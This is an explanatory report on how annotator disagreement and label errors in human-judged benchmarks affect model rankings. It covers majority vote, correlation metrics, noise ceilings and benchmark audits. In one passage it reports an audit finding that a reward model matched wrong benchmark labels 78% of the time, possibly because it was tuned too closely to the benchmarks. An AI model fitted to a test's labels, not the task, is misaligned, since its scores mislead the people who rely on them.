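# Annotator disagreement, label noise and model rankings: does weighting by agreement help?

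## How human judgements become a ranking of models

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers use to compare AI models. Some items have an answer that anyone can check, but many depend on human judgement, such as whether one sentence follows from another, how similar two words are, or which of two chatbot answers is better. For these, the benchmark's builders pay annotators, usually several per item, to provide labels or ratings. The annotators often disagree, and the builders combine their judgements into a single reference label for each item, by majority vote or by averaging. They then score every model against the reference labels and order the models by score to produce the ranking, or leaderboard.

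That reduction discards how much the annotators agreed. An item that split them evenly and an item on which they all agreed each end up with one reference label, and the usual scores count the two items equally. Agreement weighting would instead measure agreement on each item and give items with more agreement more weight in the ranking. Few studies have tested this directly on several models at once. Most of the case for and against it comes from derivations, simulations and measurements that researchers made for other purposes.

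### Accuracy against a majority label

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built a dataset of 570,152 such pairs. For about a tenth of them, including the whole test set, four people each added a label to the one the pair's writer had intended. A label became the reference label if at least three of the five people chose it. All five agreed on 58.3% of these pairs. No label got three votes on 2.0%, and Bowman and colleagues left those pairs out of training and testing. By subtraction, the other 39.7% have a reference label that one or two of the five did not choose.

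A model's score is then its accuracy,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i],$$

where $y_i$ is the reference label of item $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's answer, and the bracketed term is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Every item contributes $1/n$. All five people agreed that "The man is sleeping" contradicts a caption about a man inspecting a uniform. They split three to one to one over whether "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella" follows from a caption about a smiling costumed woman with an umbrella; "neutral" won. A model that answers "entailment" loses exactly as much on the second pair as on the first. (Dropping the 2% is already a crude agreement weight: zero for items without a majority, one for everything else.)

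The method is still in everyday use. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) scores language models on whether they can judge matches between images and sentences, and reports that OpenAI's o3 agrees with the majority of three annotators on 82.6% of entries. Preference benchmarks use the same method for pairs of model answers. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) ranks six models on MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. Jha takes a majority label per comparison and gives each model its average credit over the comparisons in which it appears. Two annotators who disagree have no majority, and the two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time, so the tie-breaking rule determines the expert label on about half the items.

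### Correlation with a mean rating

Some judgements are ratings on a scale. To build SimLex-999, a dataset of 999 word pairs, Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) asked 500 annotators to rate the similarity of the words in each pair they saw from 0 to 6. The instructions distinguished similarity from association. For example, a car is similar to a bike but only associated with petrol. About 50 annotators rated each pair. Hill and colleagues shifted the ratings of 32 annotators who consistently rated high or low, and removed 99 annotators, most of them because their ratings agreed poorly with everyone else's. Each pair's reference rating is the mean of the ratings from the remaining annotators, at least 36 per pair.

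Language models of that period stored each word as a list of numbers and scored the similarity of two words by the cosine of the angle between their lists. Hill and colleagues ranked models by how well these scores correlated with the mean ratings, and found correlations from 0.098 to 0.414. Later systems scored far higher, but the procedure has hardly changed. *MTEB* (2022) introduced a large benchmark for models that turn whole texts into such lists, with the same kind of correlation as its main metric for sentence similarity. *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026) still reports results on that benchmark this way.

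Averaging hides disagreement even more than voting does. If five annotators rate one item 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and another 1, 1, 3, 5, 5, both means are 3.0. All five annotators gave the first item that score, but only one gave it to the second, while the other four split between opposite ends of the scale. Because the correlation uses only the means, it treats the two items identically.

Real data contain such items. Wang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity*, collected 15 new ratings, on a scale from 0 to 5, for each of a set of sentence pairs from an established similarity benchmark. For two headlines that differed only in writing "Supreme Court" or "SC", the ratings ran from 4.5 to 5.0, with a mean of 4.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1. For "A man is carrying a canoe with a dog" and "A dog is carrying a man in a canoe", they ran from 0.0 to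 3.5, with a mean of 1.7 and a standard deviation of 1.0. A strong model of the time gave the headlines 3.5 and the canoe pair 4.3, so it missed the mean by 1.4 points on the headlines and 2.6 on the canoe pair. Wang and colleagues argue that the headline error is worse, because the annotators agreed so closely on that pair that 1.4 points is about 14 standard deviations. The standard evaluation does not take this into account because it ignores the spread of the ratings.

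### Two ways to correlate ranks

Spearman's rank correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to ranks instead of raw values. Sort the $n$ items by mean human rating and number them from 1 to $n$; do the same with the model's scores; then, in the form that *S-SimCSE* (2021) gives,

$$r_s = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(R_X, R_Y)}{\sigma_{R_X}\,\sigma_{R_Y}},$$

where $R_X$ and $R_Y$ are the two sets of ranks, cov is their covariance and $\sigma$ a standard deviation. The result is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Tied items share the average of the ranks they occupy.

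Kendall's tau works on pairs of items. Take every possible pair and ask whether the humans and the model put the two items in the same order. With $C$ pairs ordered alike and $D$ ordered unlike,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Tied pairs count in neither $C$ nor $D$, and a common variant reduces the denominator to account for them. A made-up example with four items illustrates both measures.

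| Item | Five ratings | Mean | Human rank | Model's score | Model's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2.8 | 2 | 0.62 | 3 |
| C | 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 | 3.0 | 3 | 0.48 | 2 |
| D | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 4 | 0.93 | 4 |

The model orders five of the six pairs as the humans do and reverses B and C. Tau is therefore (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67, and Spearman's correlation is 0.80. But the human means for B and C differ by only 0.2, and C is a contested item. If one of its annotators had given it 3 instead of 5, its mean would be 2.6, B would rank above it, and both correlations would be 1. Yet the pair B–C counts as much in tau as the pair A–D, whose order was not in doubt.

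Both measures depend only on order. James (2026) points out in *Counting on Consensus* that two sets of ratings can correlate perfectly while one is systematically higher than the other, so a model that overrates every item by the same amount is not penalised.

Researchers use Kendall's tau at two levels, which are easy to confuse. At the item level, they use it to grade a single model or an automatic metric, which is a program that scores texts such as machine translations. *DiffScore* (2026) compares metrics this way on translations into English from seven languages. BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation, averages a tau of 0.219. BERTScore, which compares the texts using a language model, averages 0.343 and so ranks higher. At the model level, researchers use tau to compare two finished rankings. Jha reports a tau of 0.467 between two rankings of six models under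 one hypothetical tie-breaking rule, which means that 11 of the 15 pairs of models are in the same order in both rankings and 4 are swapped.

### Agreement across a dataset and agreement on one item

Dataset papers usually do report agreement, as one coefficient for the whole dataset. For two annotators who choose among categories the standard figure is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

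where $P_o$ is the share of items on which they agree and $P_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. The correction can be drastic. Two annotators who agree on 80% of items have a kappa of 0.6 if each uses two labels equally often. If each gives the same label to 90% of items, chance alone yields 82% agreement and kappa falls to −0.11.

Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement rather than agreement. Its formula, $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, compares how much the annotators actually disagreed ($D_o$) with how much they would disagree by chance ($D_e$). It works with any number of annotators and with missing judgements, and on a rating scale it can count a four-point gap as worse than a one-point gap. For ratings, researchers also use the average pairwise correlation, which is the correlation between two annotators' ratings, averaged over all pairs.

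A majority vote cancels some individual noise, so it is easier to agree with than a single annotator is. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve*, o3 reaches a kappa of 0.65 against the majority label but only 0.57 to 0.61 against individual annotators. The annotators reach 0.64 to 0.68 with one another, so o3 appears level with them only when it is compared with the majority label. Averaging ratings has the same effect. On WordSim-353, an older word-pair dataset, Hill and colleagues computed an average correlation of 0.61 between two annotators and 0.76 between one annotator and the mean of the others.

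None of these coefficients can serve as a weight, because each describes a whole dataset and weights must differ between items. Two datasets with two equally common labels can both have a kappa of 0.6 but differ in where annotators disagree. In one, any two annotators have an 80% chance of agreeing on each item. In the other, annotators always agree on 60% of the items and label the rest as if by coin toss. Weighting could help considerably in the second dataset, but in the first it would only respond to chance differences in how annotators voted. Distinguishing the two requires per-item agreement, which is computed for each item from its own judgements alone. The formulas are given later, with the weights.

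SimLex-999 lies between these extremes, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.67. Hill and colleagues found that agreement was higher for abstract words than for concrete ones, and highest for adjectives. The correlation was 0.79 on adjective pairs and 0.61 on noun pairs. The published file also lists the standard deviation of the ratings beside each mean, which shows how much annotators agreed on each item.

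Hill and colleagues were unsure why annotators agreed more on adjectives, but suggested that many of the adjective pairs lie on one obvious scale, such as freezing, cold, warm, hot, which people find easy to judge alike. If so, agreement here depends more on the kind of word than on the annotators' care, and weighting by agreement would make SimLex-999 more of a test of adjectives and abstract words. That could affect the ranking, because the model that did best on adjectives, nouns and verbs alike fell behind two simpler methods on the most concrete quarter of the pairs.

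### Label error and disagreement

A label error is a reference label that is wrong by the benchmark's own definition of the task. Disagreement means that annotators voted differently, which does not by itself make the reference label wrong. A three-to-two vote can produce the right label, and five annotators who share a misconception can agree on a wrong one.

How much disagreement comes from mistakes depends on the task. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) define errors as labels assigned for invalid reasons, such as carelessness, misread instructions or a faulty interface. They cite an analysis by Zhang and colleagues of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. The hate speech dataset HateXplain provides more direct evidence,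 because its annotators also marked the words that had decided their labels. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts in that dataset on which annotators disagreed over whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. Most pairs of annotators who chose different labels had marked substantially the same words, and some had marked exactly the same ones. Some of these labels may still be errors, but annotators who marked the same words probably understood the post and drew the line between offensive and hateful in different places.

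Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, trace disagreement to three sources: the annotator, the item and the context. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put much the same division into a formula. The label that annotator $i$ gives item $j$ on occasion $t$ is

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt},$$

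where $\mu_j$ is the true label, $\beta_j$ the error that comes from the item, $\rho_i$ the annotator's stable tendency and $\sigma_{ijt}$ the noise of the moment. "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" is a difficulty of the item, since the grammar leaves open which of the two can talk. If one annotator has medical training and another has none, and they label a claim about vitamin D differently every time they see it, the source is the annotator. And someone who marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" true on one occasion and false on the next was tired or distracted, which is context.

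*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time. The survey divides the sources of disagreement into data, task and annotator. The task deserves its own category because instructions can change the ratings. The instructions for WordSim-353 did not clearly separate similarity from association, and its mean rating was 5.91 out of 10. When Hill and colleagues had 100 new annotators rate the same word pairs under the SimLex-999 instructions, the mean dropped to 4.07.

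Weighting by agreement treats a three-to-two vote the same way whether it comes from momentary slips or a real difference of view, although the remedies differ. Slips average out as more annotators judge the item, but if the annotators really hold different views, a larger panel only measures the split more precisely. The formula of Chew and colleagues, taken literally, also makes $\beta_j$ the same for every annotator, so it pushes all the votes on an item in the same direction. This moves the reference label away from the truth without changing how closely the annotators agree.

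## When noisy labels change the order of models

A wrong reference label changes the ranking only if it lowers some models' scores more than others'. This depends on how the label errors relate to the models' answers. In the simplest case, where the errors are random, a short calculation shows that the ranking stays the same.

### Random errors in categorical labels

Take a benchmark with $K$ classes on which a share $e$ of the items carry a wrong label, drawn at random from the other $K-1$ classes. Consider a model with true accuracy $a$. When it answers correctly, it matches the reference label unless that label is wrong, so it matches with probability $1-e$. When it answers wrongly, it can still match, but only if the label is wrong too and happens to be the same wrong class, which has probability $e/(K-1)$. Its expected observed accuracy is therefore

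$$a_{\text{obs}} = a(1-e) + (1-a)\frac{e}{K-1} = a\left(1-\frac{eK}{K-1}\right) + \frac{e}{K-1}.$$

The last term is the same for every model, so it cancels when two scores are subtracted, and the gap in true accuracy is multiplied by $1 - eK/(K-1)$. With four classes and 10% wrong labels, this factor is 0.87, and models with true accuracies of 90% and 88% score 81.3% and 79.6%, in the same order. The order holds until the factor reaches zero, at 50% wrong labels with two classes or 75% with four, where the labels contain no information about the right answer.

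In *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, Toner and Storkey (2024) prove the same relation and illustrate it with a neural network that reads handwritten digits. They corrupted 36% of the labels at random and plotted the network's accuracy on clean and noisy labels after each pass through the training data. The points fell almost exactly on the predicted line.

The formula gives expected scores, but scores on a real test set also vary with the sample of items. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) analyzes how random label errors affect the comparison of two binary classifiers. If each label is right with probability $q$, the expected gap in measured accuracy is $2q-1$ times the true gap. The number of items on which the models differ does not depend on the labels, so the sampling error stays about the same while the gap shrinks. If two models have accuracies of 81% and 80%, make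 their mistakes independently, and are tested on 1,500 items with perfect labels, the better model scores higher about 75% of the time. With labels that are right 80% of the time, this falls to about 65%, and getting back to 75% would take 2.8 times as many items.

Dorner and Hardt's main theorem shows that, for a large enough fixed budget of labels, the best chance of identifying the better model comes from collecting one label per item on as many items as possible. Their rough intuition is that taking the majority of three labels increases the expected gap between the models by a factor of at most 1.5, while labeling three times as many items improves precision by a factor of about 1.73. This is a problem for agreement weighting, because a benchmark with one label per item has no per-item agreement to use as a weight.

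Real annotators do not err at the same rate on every item. Toner and Storkey prove that a uniform error rate, with no preference among the wrong classes, is the only kind of error that guarantees the right winner for every possible set of models. An uneven rate is still harmless if it is uncorrelated with where the models make mistakes. If it is correlated, even random errors can reverse the order of two models. Suppose that half the items in a two-class benchmark are labeled perfectly and 30% of the labels on the other half are wrong. Measured against the correct labels, model A trails model B by 4 points on the clean half and leads by 6 on the noisy half, so it is 1 point better overall. But the label errors shrink its 6-point lead to 2.4 points, so A scores 0.8 points below B on the benchmark.

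In this example, plain accuracy already gives the noisy half less influence, because each noisy item contributes, in expectation, only a fraction of the true gap between the models. A low agreement weight would reduce the influence of those items again. That can still improve precision, but it moves the expected result further from the true one.

Errors that favour particular wrong classes have even less predictable effects. Toner and Storkey trained decision trees of increasing depth on data where 42% of the labels had moved to a particular other class. The depth that did best on noisy labels had a clean accuracy 18% below the best available. For a neural network trained on the same data, noisy and clean accuracy peaked almost together. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) shows that a classifier with the highest possible accuracy on noisy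 labels also has the highest on clean ones, as long as each class keeps its correct label more often than it gets any other. This guarantee applies only to the best possible classifier, so it doesn't cover the order of the imperfect models on a leaderboard.

### Errors that favour one model

Label errors distort a ranking most when only one of the models makes the same errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items have a wrong label, and two models answer as follows.

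| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly right on the 950 clean items | 900 | 895 |
| Truly right on the 50 mislabelled items | 40 | 15 |
| Matches the wrong label | 5 | 30 |
| True score | 940 | 910 |
| Observed score | 905 | 925 |

Model A is 3 points more accurate than model B but scores 2 points lower on the noisy labels. A loses credit for 40 correct answers on the mislabelled items, while B gains credit for 30 wrong ones. B matches 25 more of the wrong labels than A does, which outweighs A's lead of 5 on the clean items. If the 50 label errors had fallen at random across a four-class benchmark, A would still have led, with an expected score of about 894 to B's 866.

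An error rate of 5% is realistic. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* estimates an average label error rate of at least 3.3% across ten widely used test sets, and a rate of at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs.

With two classes, Dorner and Hardt give the exact condition for a reversal. Let $d_b$ be the share of items that only the better model gets right and $d_w$ the share that only the worse one does. Let $q_b$ and $q_w$ be the accuracy of the labels on those two groups of items. The expected observed gap is

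$$(2q_b - 1)\,d_b - (2q_w - 1)\,d_w.$$

Items on which the models agree don't affect the difference between their scores, however bad the labels are. If only the better model is right on 10% of items ($d_b$) and only the worse model is right on 8% ($d_w$), the better model leads by 2 points. If labels are 95% accurate on the items where only the worse model is right, the ranking reverses once labels are less than 86% accurate on the items where only the better model is right, a gap of just over 9 points.

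At least one model resembles model B. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks and looked for items where stronger models were more likely to contradict the reference label. A panel of strong models judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had a wrong label. Most reward models, which are trained to score the answers of other models, agreed with the wrong labels 38% of the time. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which ranks high on one of the benchmarks, did so 78% of the time. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers tuned it too closely to them, but they cannot tell which. On a benchmark with 5% wrong labels, a 40-point difference in agreement with those labels changes observed accuracy by 2 points.

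Many of the errors came from how the benchmarks were built. Some labels followed a mechanical rule, such as marking a short answer as correct because the template called for one. Others repeated mistakes from older datasets. Adding more annotators would not average out such errors. If annotators had agreed on the wrong label, agreement weighting would give the items that favour model B full weight, or more.

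The same arithmetic applies when an AI judge supplies the labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) considers a judge that accepts a right answer with probability $q_1$ and rejects a wrong one with probability $q_0$. A model with true accuracy $\theta$ then scores $\theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$ on average. If both rates are the same for every model, all gaps shrink by the same factor. But suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers from both A and B, while accepting 20% of A's wrong answers and 40% of B's, perhaps because B writes more convincingly. If A's true accuracy is 70% and B's is 65%, A scores 69.0% on average and B scores 72.5%.

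Fiedler compared two real models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. In mathematics, one model was truly ahead by 0.3 points, but one judge's raw verdicts put the other ahead by 4.6 points. In biology, the judges were far better at telling right from wrong answers for one model than for the other, and a standard correction that assumed the same error rates for both gave a confident result in favor of the worse model.

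A simulation with random label errors is therefore a weak test of a ranking. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark that covers several countries, reports 1,000 simulations that flip labels at random, at rates based on observed disagreement. The simulated rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.933 to 0.975 with the original. Random flips mostly shrink the gaps between models, so we would expect the rankings to be stable. As the paper acknowledges, the result does not rule out systematic bias.

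### Random error in mean ratings

For ratings, random error is more benign. Let $T_i$ be the true rating of item $i$, meaning the average that an unlimited number of annotators from the same population would give. The reference rating from a finite panel is $Y_i = T_i + E_i$, where the error $E_i$ averages to zero for each item and is unrelated to the models' scores $M_i$. Since the error is unrelated to $M$, it adds nothing to the covariance: $\operatorname{cov}(M,Y) = \operatorname{cov}(M,T)$. It does add to the variance of the ratings, which appears in the denominator of the correlation. The expected Pearson correlation, up to a small-sample error, is therefore

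$$\rho(M,Y) = \rho(M,T)\sqrt{R}, \qquad R = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(T) + \overline{\operatorname{Var}(E_i)}},$$

where the bar denotes an average over items. $R$ is the reliability, the share of the variance in the reference ratings that would recur with new annotators. With a reliability of 0.64, true correlations of 0.90 and 0.85 become 0.72 and 0.68.

The factor $\sqrt{R}$ is the same for every model, so random error doesn't change their expected order. This holds even if errors are larger on some items than others, because only their average variance enters the formula. An item that annotators disagree on adds a noisier term to the covariance, but the noise is as likely to raise the covariance as to lower it. Wrong categorical labels have a different effect because they shrink an item's expected contribution towards zero.

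Random error makes the ranking less precise. Suppose two models have true correlations of 0.80 and 0.78 on a set of 200 items, their scores correlate at 0.8 with each other, and the ratings have a reliability of 0.7. Error in the ratings alone then puts the worse model ahead about a quarter of the time. With 800 items, this happens about 9% of the time. Each item's contribution to this risk is its error variance times the squared difference between the two models' standardised scores on it. A contested item therefore adds to the risk only if the two models score it differently. Weights that reduce the influence of noisy items could recover some of the lost precision.

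Systematic error affects the expected scores themselves. Suppose that the true ratings, as defined above, are the sum of what the benchmark's builders meant to measure and a bias that most annotators share. The two are uncorrelated and account for 80% and 20% of the variance, respectively. Model A correlates at 0.80 with the intended quantity and not at all with the bias. Model B correlates at 0.75 with the intended quantity and at 0.30 with the bias. Even with unlimited annotators, A scores 0.72 and B scores 0.80. The vague instructions of WordSim-353 could produce an error of this kind, in favour of models that capture association. Reliability does not reveal the error, because a shared bias recurs with every new panel and so counts as signal.

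The common factor does not apply exactly to rank correlations such as Kendall's tau. Random error reverses the human order of two items with some probability $f$, which multiplies the pair's expected contribution to tau by $1-2f$. This probability is close to zero when the items' true ratings are far apart and approaches one half when they are nearly equal. Random error therefore lowers tau more for a model that is good at fine distinctions than for one that is good at coarse ones.

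Spearman's correlation has the same weakness, because an item's rank is a count of the items rated below it. *BatchEval* (2024), which proposes a way to score texts with language models, includes an informal proof that a small disturbance does the least damage when the scores are spread evenly. So a factor of $\sqrt{R}$ is an approximation for Spearman's correlation, and it gets less accurate if the ratings are bunched together or the error is much larger in one part of the scale.

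### Noise ceilings

A perfect model would predict the true rating of every item, so $\rho(M,T)$ would be 1 and its expected correlation with the reference ratings would be $\sqrt{R}$, which is called the noise ceiling.

To calculate it, researchers need the reliability of the mean rating. One common method starts from $R_1$, the reliability of a single annotator's rating, and applies the Spearman–Brown formula for the mean of $k$ ratings:

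$$R_k = \frac{kR_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}.$$

Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIBE*, asked people to rate how strongly properties such as colour or pleasantness apply to words. A single rating had a reliability of 0.40, which rises to 0.84 for the mean of eight. The ceiling on a model's correlation with that mean is therefore 0.92, the square root of 0.84. Their language models' scores correlated with the mean ratings at 0.73, or 80% of that ceiling.

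The ceiling is much higher than a typical annotator's score. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026) reports both the ceiling and the average correlation between one annotator and the mean of the others as benchmarks for 16 language models. In the data of Kolling and colleagues, the formulas imply that one annotator would correlate with the mean of seven others at about 0.57. A model at 0.73 would be well above that and still have considerable room for improvement.

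The effect of random error varies greatly between datasets. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) estimates a reliability of only 0.138 for a single rating of how safe a place looks in an image. One rating per image would put the ceiling at 0.37, and raising it to 0.90 would take 27 ratings per image. SimLex-999, by contrast, has a pairwise correlation of 0.67 between annotators and dozens of ratings per word pair, which put the ceiling at about 0.99. Random error can hardly have affected a ranking on SimLex-999, so weights meant to reduce it would help little there.

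Standard reliability coefficients assume the same error variance on every item, and often the same number of ratings. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, drops both assumptions. For an item with $m_i$ ratings whose sample variance is $s_i^2$, the error variance of the mean is $s_i^2/m_i$. Subtracting the average of these from the variance of the mean ratings leaves an estimate of the true variance, which gives

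$$\rho\text{-Perfect} = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i^2/m_i}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}}.$$

The estimate assumes that annotators' errors on the same item are uncorrelated. If annotators share a mistake, the formula counts it as true variance and overestimates the ceiling. Cumlin also recommends at least 50 items with three or more ratings each.

The square of ρ-Perfect should equal the test-retest correlation, which is the correlation between two independent rounds of rating. Cumlin knew of no public dataset with two rounds of ratings, and so simulated them by randomly splitting the annotators in half. The prediction uses only the first half's ratings.

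| Dataset | Predicted correlation | Actual correlation |
|---|---|---|
| BVCC (speech quality) | 0.798 | 0.801 |
| MovieLens (films) | 0.734 | 0.728 |
| SOMOS (speech quality) | 0.258 | 0.297 |
| MERP (emotion in music) | 0.499 | 0.502 |

Three of the four predictions are within 0.01. The advantage over older coefficients is clearest on MovieLens, where films have between 5 and 583 ratings. In a similar comparison, a standard intraclass correlation predicted 0.898 there. The halves come from the same pool of annotators with the same instructions, so the check would not reveal a bias that all the annotators share.

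Cumlin then applied the measure to DNSMOS Pro, a model that predicts how people rate the quality of speech recordings. On 2,500 clips with five ratings each, its predictions correlated with the mean ratings at 0.873, against a ceiling of 0.954. On clips with sudden bursts of distortion, the correlation was only 0.392. The ceiling was also lower for these clips, at 0.701, but the model reached 56% of it, compared with 92% overall, so noisy ratings explain only part of the poor result. A subset's ceiling can also be low because its clips are all of similar quality, even if annotators disagreed no more than usual. The true variance is then small, and the same amount of error makes up a larger share of the total variance.

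*Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (Pieper and Voran, 2026) derives essentially the same ceiling for mean opinion scores, the averages of quality votes from 1 to 5 that engineers use to evaluate audio and video. Pieper and Voran assume only that the average vote on a file approaches its true quality as the number of votes grows. They also show that a model's expected mean squared error is at least the average vote variance divided by the number of votes per file. Across 18 tests that averaged between 3.5 and 28 votes per file, the correlation ceilings ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. These are expected values, so a model can exceed one by luck but not consistently. Pieper and Voran leave Spearman's correlation to future work.

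Pieper and Voran's analysis also shows that uneven error is unavoidable on a bounded scale. A file can have a true quality of exactly 5 only if everyone gives it a 5, so votes can vary in the middle of the scale but not at its ends. When a dataset does not include vote variances, they estimate them with a binomial model as $(T-1)(5-T)/4$, where $T$ is the true quality. This equals 1.0 for a true quality of 3 and 0.44 for one of 4.5. The model overstated the average variance on all but one of the 18 tests, but its correlation ceilings were within about 0.02 of those from the actual votes.

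### Dividing by the ceiling

Researchers often divide a model's correlation with the ratings by the noise ceiling to estimate its correlation with error-free ratings. This is a case of a correction that Charles Spearman published in 1904. *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (Moss, 2019) gives the corrected value for two noisy measurements as the observed correlation divided by the square root of the product of their reliabilities.

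Dividing scores by an estimated ceiling cannot change the ranking on a single dataset, even if the estimate is poor, because every model's score is divided by the same positive number. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) applied Spearman's correction to two measures of how hard training images are. They got correlations above 1 in 70 of 100 image classes because some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero or negative. A positive estimate that is too low would similarly inflate the scores on a leaderboard, but all by the same factor.

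The order of scores on different datasets can change when each score is taken relative to its dataset's ceiling. In one set of sentences that Kolling and colleagues used, the context weakened the link between a word and a property. The correlation was 0.69 for these sentences and 0.73 for words on their own, but the sentences also had a lower ceiling. Relative to the ceilings, the correlations were 0.81 for the sentences and 0.80 for the words, a difference well within the margin of error.

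The order can also change on a single dataset if the correction accounts for the models' own noise. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) describes a measure that divides the raw correlation by the square root of the human reliability times the model's reliability, though it reports uncorrected correlations. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses a similar adjustment based on ten separately trained copies of each model. Suppose the human reliability is 0.81. A perfectly stable model with a raw correlation of 0.60 rises to 0.67, but a model with a raw correlation of 0.55 and a reliability of 0.64 rises to 0.76 and now ranks higher. The correction estimates how well a model would do if its random variation were averaged away, so the uncorrected order is the relevant one for someone who will run the model only once.

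## How far corrected labels and different annotators reorder leaderboards

In theory, label errors that favour one model can reverse a ranking. To see how often this happens, several research groups have corrected well-known benchmarks and scored the same models again. They did not test agreement weighting, but if replacing the wrong labels barely changes the order of the models, giving doubtful items less weight is unlikely to improve it much.

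### How to audit a benchmark

An auditor first flags suspect items, usually those where the reference label contradicts several strong models' answers. Annotators then relabel these items, mixed with a random sample of unflagged ones, without seeing the old labels, the models' answers or which items were flagged. The auditor rescores every model with the new labels and reports both the change in scores and Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings.

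The random sample shows how many errors the flags missed. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026), in *SALUS*, audited BIRD, a benchmark of questions that AI systems must translate into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Their program flagged 37.2% of the 1,534 reference queries in its development set as wrong. Two doctoral students also checked a random sample of 200, and two professors settled their disagreements. In that sample, the program had flagged 86% of the wrong queries and 9% of the correct ones. If the true error rate is $e$, the program should flag $0.86e + 0.09(1-e)$ of all queries, so

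$$e = \frac{0.372 - 0.09}{0.86 - 0.09} \approx 0.37,$$

with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 43%.

Rescoring should also account for how the checked items were sampled. If annotators checked one in ten unflagged items, each correction among those items represents ten in the benchmark and should count ten times in a model's estimated score.

Checking only the items that strong models fail, instead of a sample, biases the correction towards those models. They regain the credit they lost to wrong labels, but keep the credit they got by matching a wrong label. Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 labels are wrong, and models A and B have the same score. On the mislabelled items, each model gives the right answer 60 times, matches the wrong label 30 times and gives some other answer 10 times. Correcting all 100 labels raises both scores by 3 points. If the auditor checks only the items that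 A failed, they find 70 of the 100 errors. A gains 60 items and loses none. If B's answers are independent of A's, B gains 42 and loses 21. A now leads by 3.9 points, although the models are equally good. Checking only the items that every model fails has a similar flaw, because it cannot lower any score.

Wrong labels can give a model a lot of undeserved credit. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) rescored 103 image classifiers on ImageNet-Hard, a set of 10,980 images that the model CLIP got wrong in all 324 zoomed crops. About half the images come from ImageNet, for which new human labels exist. According to those labels, the benchmark accepts no correct answer for 32% of these images. Accepting the new labels alongside the original ones raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. On the images that contain an ImageNet class, replacing the original labels with the new ones raised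 it only from 64.3% to 65.3%. Of the answers previously marked wrong, 26% became right, which added about 9 points, but 13% of those previously marked right became wrong, which removed about 8.

Checking labels on only one side of a comparison can also distort it. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six language models review short programs, sometimes giving only a verdict and sometimes adding an explanation and a fix. The longer prompt raised the share of programs labelled correct that the models rejected by 5.4 percentage points. Farrag then looked for inputs that would break the programs rejected under the longer prompt, and found defects in 79 that had passed an earlier audit. With adjudicated labels, the rejection rates were 3.7% for a verdict alone and 5.9% for the longer prompt, which reduced the difference to 2.2 points. Some of that reduction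 is real, because the defects are real. But Farrag checked every program rejected under the longer prompt and none of those rejected only under the shorter one, which biases the comparison in favour of the longer prompt.

### Finding the suspect items

Using models to find label errors became common after Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller studied ten test sets in 2021. Their method, confident learning, flags items for which a trained classifier confidently predicts a label different from the reference label. They also found that label errors can change which model ranks higher.

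When many models misclassify an image, that is strong evidence that its label is wrong. Guo counts 11.1% of labels as wrong across ImageNet's validation set. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, 61% have wrong labels. Another 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so few of these images are simply hard. Each time a stricter filter halves the number of remaining images, the share of wrong labels grows by a factor of about 1.4. Researchers who build a difficult benchmark from items that current models get wrong therefore also collect label errors.

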